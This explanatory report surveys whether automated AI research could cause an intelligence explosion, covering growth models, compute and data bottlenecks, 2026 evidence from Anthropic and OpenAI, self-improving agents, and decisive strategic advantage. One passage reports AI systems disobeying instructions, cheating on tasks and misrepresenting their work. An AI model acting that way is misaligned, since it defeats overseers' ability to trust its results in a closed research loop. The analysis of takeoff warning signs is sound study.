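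Research needs many different tasks, and extra work on one can only partly make up for too little work on another. Suppose the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions and AI can do 90% of them. With unlimited efficiency, AI would finish its share almost instantly, and all the human researchers could move to the remaining 10%. Research would become ten times as fast and then stop speeding up. In Tadepalli's main calibration, where tasks can partly replace one another, the limit for the same 90% is a speed-up of about 370 times. Efficiency alone therefore can't sustain an acceleration, and AI also has to keep taking over tasks that still require people.

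Greater capability alone is not enough either, for a different reason. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. If AI learns to do more kinds of task but becomes no more efficient, the company spreads the same computing power over more of the work. It can never have more than the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, so its progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

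In this model, an explosion therefore happens only if doubling research input more than doubles both efficiency and the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. Each condition is similar to r > 1. Whichever grows more slowly, efficiency or the ceiling, determines the long-run growth rate.

When Tadepalli ran the model with data on recent AI progress, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. The inputs are very uncertain and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the 49% is not a forecast. The more informative result is that efficiency was usually the weaker condition. It suggests that the cost of running an AI model may matter more for whether progress accelerates than the new abilities that get most of the attention at its release.

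Forethought starts its analysis at the point where AI can do every research task. In Tadepalli's model, AI never quite reaches that point, but an explosion can still happen if the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough. Anyone who waits for full automation before treating an explosion as possible could therefore wait too long.

Both conditions could hold even if AI improved only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into the loop, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and much more slowly at running a business or negotiating a treaty. The loop could then accelerate without giving its owner a comparable advantage over governments or rival companies. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress on the narrow tasks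 may eventually spill over into the others.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so a program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor. Its progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds. A measure can even go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system became perfectly reliable at a fixed set of tasks, that average would be infinite, but the system might still be unable to do anything outside that set.

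## What could slow a takeoff or stop it?

In the standard growth model, an acceleration can stop only because ideas get harder to find. Real AI research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on, people for the tasks AI can't do, and time for slow steps such as training runs. A shortage of any of these could slow a takeoff even if r, the returns to research effort, were well above 1. Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence on each shortage in September 2026 and concluded that automated research could plausibly overcome them all, but they called the evidence mixed and in some cases indirect.

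### Diminishing returns

Researchers can find each idea only once. Tadepalli notes that AI developers have already used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers.

The most cited estimates of r for AI come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared how fast research effort and software efficiency had grown in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field, and efficiency by earlier estimates of how fast the computing power needed for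 a given level of performance had fallen. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Doubling the cumulative research effort makes software 30% more efficient at the bottom of that range and 6.5 times as efficient at the top.

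Counting papers also misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Residual connections, a component of most language models, draw heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled each year. Those figures give an r of about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true r could be higher.

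Another bias may make the historical estimates of r too high for a case where the stock of chips is fixed. All the estimates come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly, and some improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in large training runs. Some of the progress credited to better ideas may therefore have come from bigger computers.

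Chan and colleagues calculated how fast an explosion would be if the central estimates were right. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then speeds up progress by 31% (a factor of 2^0.39), so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assumed that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today.

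For this to happen, r would have to stay near its estimated value while software became several hundred times as efficient, and nothing else could run short. The calculation also sets λ at 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although in practice they would duplicate some of one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either exponent. However, the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

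### Compute for experiments

Testing a new training method takes computing power. If the number of chips stayed fixed, millions of AI researchers would have to share them. They could partly make up for this by designing experiments more carefully and choosing the most promising ones. But if every important idea needed a large test, most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

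Ho and Whitfill made a simple correction for this. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research. After some adjustments, they put computing power at about two thirds of the cost of research. In the Cobb-Douglas model, which is common in economics, extra labour can always make up for missing chips, but less and less effectively. With a two-thirds share for computing power, increasing only labour cuts r to a third of its original value. The central estimates of r fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. With the same correction, each doubling in the tenfold calculation takes nearly one and a half times as long as the last, so progress slows down.

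Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular degree of substitution between labour and chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the actual degree. This is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how much companies change their mix of two inputs when one becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion needs only r > 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research, however many researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. In that case a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

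One estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, which suggests that chips and researchers replace each other easily.

The result reverses if experiments have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu's second version replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, each on about the scale of its largest models. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew so much that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. If people could easily have replaced experiments, the companies should have shifted their spending towards people, yet they spent a growing share of their research money on computing power. In this version σ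 was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second result makes an explosion look less likely than the first does, but the data behind it are weak. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed its answer, which should not have happened if it were the right model.

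Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments as long as the experiments stay the same size. If they have to keep up with the frontier, better software improves the experiments and the main training run by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments the chips can run doesn't change.

A better reply is that researchers may not need to experiment at the largest scale. If they could learn as much from a run one thousandth of the size, they could do 1,000 experiments with the same compute. A one-off gain like this would not remove the ceiling, but AI researchers would keep raising it if they kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs. Developers already use small runs to predict how performance will improve with scale, but it is less clear whether they can use them to identify which new methods will work in much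 larger runs.

A compute bottleneck could also take effect too late to prevent a hard takeoff. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times as fast, but at that pace a year's progress takes 12 days. Diminishing returns would eventually slow it down, but several years' worth of progress might come first. The result depends heavily on σ, since a value close to zero would allow hardly any speed-up.

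### Data

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of AI progress. Human experts may also struggle to produce useful training examples for systems that are better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around the shortage of data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check shows which ones succeeded, and the model learns from the results. Genewein and colleagues think that training on self-generated data could overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. The method suits AI research well, because an AI can change some training code, run it and measure the effect. It suits biology less well, because feedback often comes from slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to make a takeoff uneven than to prevent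 one. AI could become far better than people at AI research while its knowledge of biology improved much more slowly.

Ho and Whitfill would also consider an explosion less likely if most past software progress came from better data. They add that AI could improve the data too, for example by filtering out poor material or writing more varied practice problems.

### Tasks that resist automation

In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on the speed of research, and the ceiling rises only as AI takes over more of them. Tadepalli estimated how fast it rises from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts, and this length has doubled every four to seven months. By this estimate, each doubling of research effort produces about 3.45 doublings of the ceiling,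 well above the one needed for acceleration. The equivalent figure for efficiency is 1.07. Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals that extend below 1.

METR tests AI on software and research tasks with known human completion times. Choosing which problems are worth working on is harder to test this way. Anthropic says its people still do this. If AI learned such tasks much more slowly than the ones METR tests, the ceiling would rise more slowly than Tadepalli's figure suggests. Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would delay the rest.

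Automation elsewhere in the economy could help remove some bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better AI could help engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips could run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over tasks quickly enough.

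A shortage of chips that stopped a software explosion might only postpone a wider one. The delay could still be valuable, because new chip factories take years to build. A takeoff that had to wait for them would give governments much more time to respond than one driven by software alone, even if its final stage were very fast.

### Steps that take time

The largest training runs can take three months or more, and Burtsev shows how such a delay limits a runaway loop. If each improvement leads to 1.5 further improvements in the next generation of AI, and a generation takes three months, the gains can multiply at most about fivefold in a year, however much money or labour the developer adds. With one-month generations, the limit would be about 130-fold. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model repeatedly after its main training run, or by shortening the next one,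 as Forethought suggested. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

Research also takes time because some steps depend on the results of others. The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that growth models neglect this. They allow for some duplicated work but still assume that every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell gives the example of raising a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

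Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up a problem and combine their results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

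AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. But copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He objects mainly to forecasts of its timing, and his objection applies more to growth in the number of AI researchers than to growth in their intelligence.

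### The philosophical case against a singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it depends on assumptions about growth that have too little support, and that the best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers in 2010 and Bostrom in 2014, don't provide that support. Chalmers, for instance, assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Unless something like this is true, self-improvement can continue forever and achieve very little, as it does when Yudkowsky's k is below 1.

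This is a good objection to Good's original argument, which left the size of each gain open, but it doesn't show that the gains will shrink. Thorstad has also written that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, doublings must keep getting slower, even when AI does all the research. That doesn't follow, because the AI workforce may grow faster than the difficulty, as it does in the faster of Forethought's two examples. His published paper doesn't make this mistake.

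Other replies defend a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote, describes the hypothesis as the claim that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could still change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

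Thorstad's criticism is strongest against growth that continues through a very large number of doublings. Nobody has shown that r would stay above 1 for that long, and Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained growth is a strong assumption. They expect growth to level off, but say that nobody knows when. On Chan and colleagues' figures, a tenfold pace would require only eight or nine doublings, so growth could end soon afterwards and still have produced years' worth of progress in a few months.

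### What would settle these questions?

Researchers could measure most of these frictions directly, though much of the necessary information exists only inside AI companies.

| Friction | Useful measurement | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Gains in the efficiency of frontier models, compared with spending on people, experiments and AI labour | Tadepalli; Chan and colleagues |
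| Compute for experiments | Progress by researchers with randomly assigned computing budgets, and how well methods from small runs work in large ones | Ho and Whitfill |
| Data | Results of training runs that vary the algorithm and the data separately | Ho and Whitfill |
| Tasks that resist automation | Which research tasks still need people, and how much they delay the rest | Chan and colleagues |
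| Training and other delays | Time from an improvement in AI to its effect on later research | Burtsev |
| Limits to parallel work | Progress in a fixed period as more AI agents work on the same problem | Trammell |

Better data on how fast efficiency is improving may be the most valuable. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. This comparison does not cover compute for experiments. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten.

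A method that works in small training runs may not work at the frontier. This may be the hardest source of friction to test, because testing it requires a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

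## How far has AI research been automated so far?

Most of the evidence on automated AI research comes from the companies doing it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on their own work, mostly on how much AI does, measured in lines of code or hours of agent time. METR has also tried to measure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. This is a separate question because AI can do a great deal of a company's work without the company's models improving much faster.

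### How much of the work AI does

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

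In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in Chan and colleagues' *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper estimates the share of all research and development that Claude leads, meaning work that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision. The estimate rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. A model that rates work from written records may miss what people contributed in conversation, and it may overlook the same errors as the model it is rating. These problems would probably affect the March and August estimates alike, so the steep rise is more believable than the exact level. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, that much automation would not transform the pace of research by itself. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took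 as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the people's working time. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

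These agents still depend heavily on people. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Hours of agent time are also a poor measure of research progress, because a night spent on a hopeless approach counts as much as a night spent finding a serious bug.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

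Speeding up one step of a project leaves the other steps as slow as before. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: four to write the code, three to run experiments on scarce chips, and three to decide what to try and interpret the results. If AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes six weeks, so research is only about 1.7 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic already faces it, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review the code.

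Extra code may also be worth less than the code people would have written anyway. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have spent four years on those errors, so Anthropic did not gain four years of research. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

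It may still imply a substantial gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line of code is as good as before, a researcher's total output more than doubles under every standard economic model he tried. As a simple illustration, in a Cobb-Douglas model where code and all other work matter equally, eight times the code with no more of anything else gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the 800 fixes show why equal quality is a strong assumption.

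Staff estimates have a similar problem. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a wider survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

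### Is AI progress itself speeding up?

The best public evidence comes from an outside evaluation. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. Their main measure was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If so, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

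The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

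METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

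Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version, which METR read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible.

OpenAI's September account gives no figure for how much faster its models are improving. OpenAI reports that in August, experiments per active researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But its computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, so the increase may not be entirely due to agents. The company expects overall progress to speed up by less than one might infer from such counts, although many of its staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

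Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas. A company could report such wide use whether or not its models were improving faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the company's pace of AI progress. Suppose half of AI progress used to come from better algorithms and half from bigger training runs. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and if labour and chips matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas model, tripling the pace with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so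 the required speed-up keeps growing.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, guesses that Anthropic's researchers would now have to be about ten times as fast. This is close to the 12-fold gain staff informally report. But the estimate depends on the model. If computing power gets the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave it, tripling the pace would take 27 times the labour.

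Anthropic's earlier estimate was even higher. After the March poll, it said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold based on the poll's figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up in everything researchers do would be enough. If METR's estimate and the staff's 12-fold figure are both roughly right, Anthropic greatly underestimated how much speeding up researchers' work speeds up overall progress. That would also be evidence against the strictest compute bottlenecks, in which a shortage of chips makes extra research labour almost useless.

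### Systems that improve part of themselves

Some smaller systems have closed a loop completely, though only around one part of the AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. It starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round:

1. The program picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
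2. A language model studies the logs of tasks the agent failed and suggests a change to its design.
3. The agent edits its own code to make the change.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. The gains were smaller when the original agent made all the edits, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents. This is a modest form of recursive self-improvement, but the underlying language model, the test tasks and the rule for choosing which agent to modify never changed. As *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out, a system can keep producing better agents with a fixed update strategy, so a rising score alone doesn't show that its ability to improve has grown.

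AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves other programs instead of its own harness. People give it a program and code that scores the program automatically. Gemini models propose changes, the scoring code tests them, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best versions. In one case it sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore sped up the training of the models that drive it, but only slightly, since 1% of a three-month training run is less than a day. People also chose the problem and defined what counted as better.

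### Can AI do open-ended research?

AI does best when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up by as much.

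In a more open experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for the weak model's own performance, to 100%, for the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings, and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, a problem with small experiments that could make compute a bottleneck even for skilled agents.

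Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement, using 129 moments it had selected because a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Claude saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time.

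AI systems also fail in more basic ways. Chan and colleagues report that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. Misrepresented results would be a serious problem in a closed loop, where AI decides which results to build on. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though they may need hours or days.

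Even so, AI can sometimes complete a whole research project. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But producing one acceptable paper is much easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on next, and a single success is little evidence of how often other attempts would fail.

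### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what risks and rules might follow.

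Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a gradual path from coding assistants to autonomous researchers, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies.

These numbers don't represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. They found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, including some contacts from a training programme in AI alignment. The interviews took place before most of the company figures above existed, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

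Participants were also asked whether companies would release AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep it for themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The most common reason given for secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Participants also pointed out that chips serving customers can't run research at the same time. However, companies need revenue to pay for those chips, which is a reason to release.

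### Early signs of a hard takeoff

AI has largely taken over writing code, and it can run and improve experiments when success is easy to measure. People still choose most of the problems, judge which results to trust, and decide whether to commit chips to a large training run. No company has reported an AI that designs and trains its own successor without human help. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

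A faster pace does not by itself show that a takeoff has begun. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that method, so the acceleration is not evidence of a self-improving loop. Anthropic's acceleration could likewise be a single step up, in which case each coming year would bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. In a takeoff, the pace would keep rising, perhaps to four and then eight times the old rate, without a matching rise in computing power. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, but one observed doubling is not enough to establish whether the acceleration will compound.

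Anthropic has adopted an early warning threshold that applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation rather than more chips is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

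Changes inside the research process could give earlier warning of a hard takeoff than the pace of progress would. At OpenAI, the signs would be a sharp fall in human interventions on long tasks and a rise in the share of agent work that goes into planning. A shorter time between model generations would be more worrying still, especially if new models began to train their successors in weeks instead of months. Another sign would be AI becoming good at using small experiments to predict what works in large ones, because research would then be less limited by compute.

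Some of these signs are becoming harder to read. METR could say only that Mythos Preview handled tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because its tests did not go much further. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If companies keep their best research systems for themselves, as half of the interviewees who gave a clear answer predicted, the public models will lag further behind as progress speeds up. Outsiders could then miss the start of a takeoff unless companies have to report on their internal models.

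## Would the first project to take off leave everyone else behind?

One handler could decide the outcome only if the first project finished far enough ahead of everyone else to take complete control of the world. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

The single agency that runs a singleton need not be a dictator, or even an AI. Yudkowsky's examples include a superintelligence that keeps advanced manufacturing to itself, a federal world government with its own army, and a computer system that obeys an 80% vote of the population. A project could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it, and countries could form a singleton by treaty without any of them ever having had that advantage.

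Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely. If the runner-up is six months behind and the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader has superintelligence before the runner-up's takeoff begins. If the takeoff lasts ten years, both projects are partway through for nearly all of that time, probably along with many others, and neither is far ahead. A lead of a few months could therefore be trivial or decisive, depending on how long the takeoff lasts.

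### What a three-month lead is worth

The accelerating growth curve worked out earlier (p = 1.25) gives a rough idea of how a fixed lead in time gains value. Suppose a rival follows the same curve three months behind. At first the leader's software is about 1.2 times as efficient as the rival's. At year 5 it is about three times as efficient, and at year 5.5 about 14 times. The table compares this with slowing and steady growth.

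| Leader's efficiency relative to the rival's | Slowing growth (p = 0.9) | Steady growth (p = 1) | Accelerating growth (p = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.19 times | 1.19 times | 1.18 times |
| Year 3 | 1.16 times | 1.19 times | 1.41 times |
| Year 5 | 1.14 times | 1.19 times | 3.1 times |
| Year 5.5 | 1.13 times | 1.19 times | 14 times |

A project with a three-month lead is ahead by however many doublings it completes in three months, so the gap widens only while doublings keep getting shorter. A minimum time per doubling would therefore limit the gap as well as the speed of the takeoff. If each doubling took at least three months, the gap would stop growing at a factor of two. If the minimum were one month, it would stop at a factor of eight.

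A shortage of chips could set a rival back much further than a late start. Suppose the rival starts on the same day with the same software, but has half as much computing power for research. In this model (λ = 0.75), its software improves only about 60% as fast as the leader's did at the same level of efficiency. At year 5, the leader's software is about 170 times as efficient as the rival's, and the leader still has twice as many chips to run it on.

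Both calculations assume that the rival learns nothing from the leader, and both measure only software efficiency. The leader has 14 times as many AI researchers per chip, but it does research only about seven times as fast as a rival with the same chips and the same stock of ideas, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. It doesn't have 14 times as many factories, soldiers or power stations, and it may not be better at anything except AI research.

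Yudkowsky made a similar point about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Suppose a hundred groups are trying to make such machines copy themselves, and one succeeds a week before the others. On one estimate, the copies could spread across the Earth in two days. But the group would still need to design weapons or surveillance systems for the machines to build, and a week might be far too short for that. Self-replication also comes in degrees. By the time one country's machines could make all of their own parts, other countries' machines might make 90% of theirs, and everyone would still have nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky accepted that nanotechnology might therefore arrive without giving any country a decisive advantage, but he thought AI was different.

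### Would the gains stay inside one project?

In his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that develops tools that improve one another and keeps the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thought the closest real case was Doug Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. Within a few years Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

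Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop contained too little of what drove his progress. If a company produces only 1% of the advances it uses, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5%. A local explosion would require one project to do most of this work itself, including the research. Races between such projects would then become unstable. Yudkowsky imagined rival teams of uploads, human minds running on computers, that think 10,000 times as fast as people. If one team makes its uploads 50% faster and keeps the method to itself for 50 minutes, it gains about half a year of extra thinking time, which it can use to look for the next improvement.

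Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor pull far ahead, including unequal resources, early wins that make later ones easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. The gap narrows when information leaks, or when competitors share technical standards, trade, or own shares in one another. The form of life we belong to seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily in those cases. He saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

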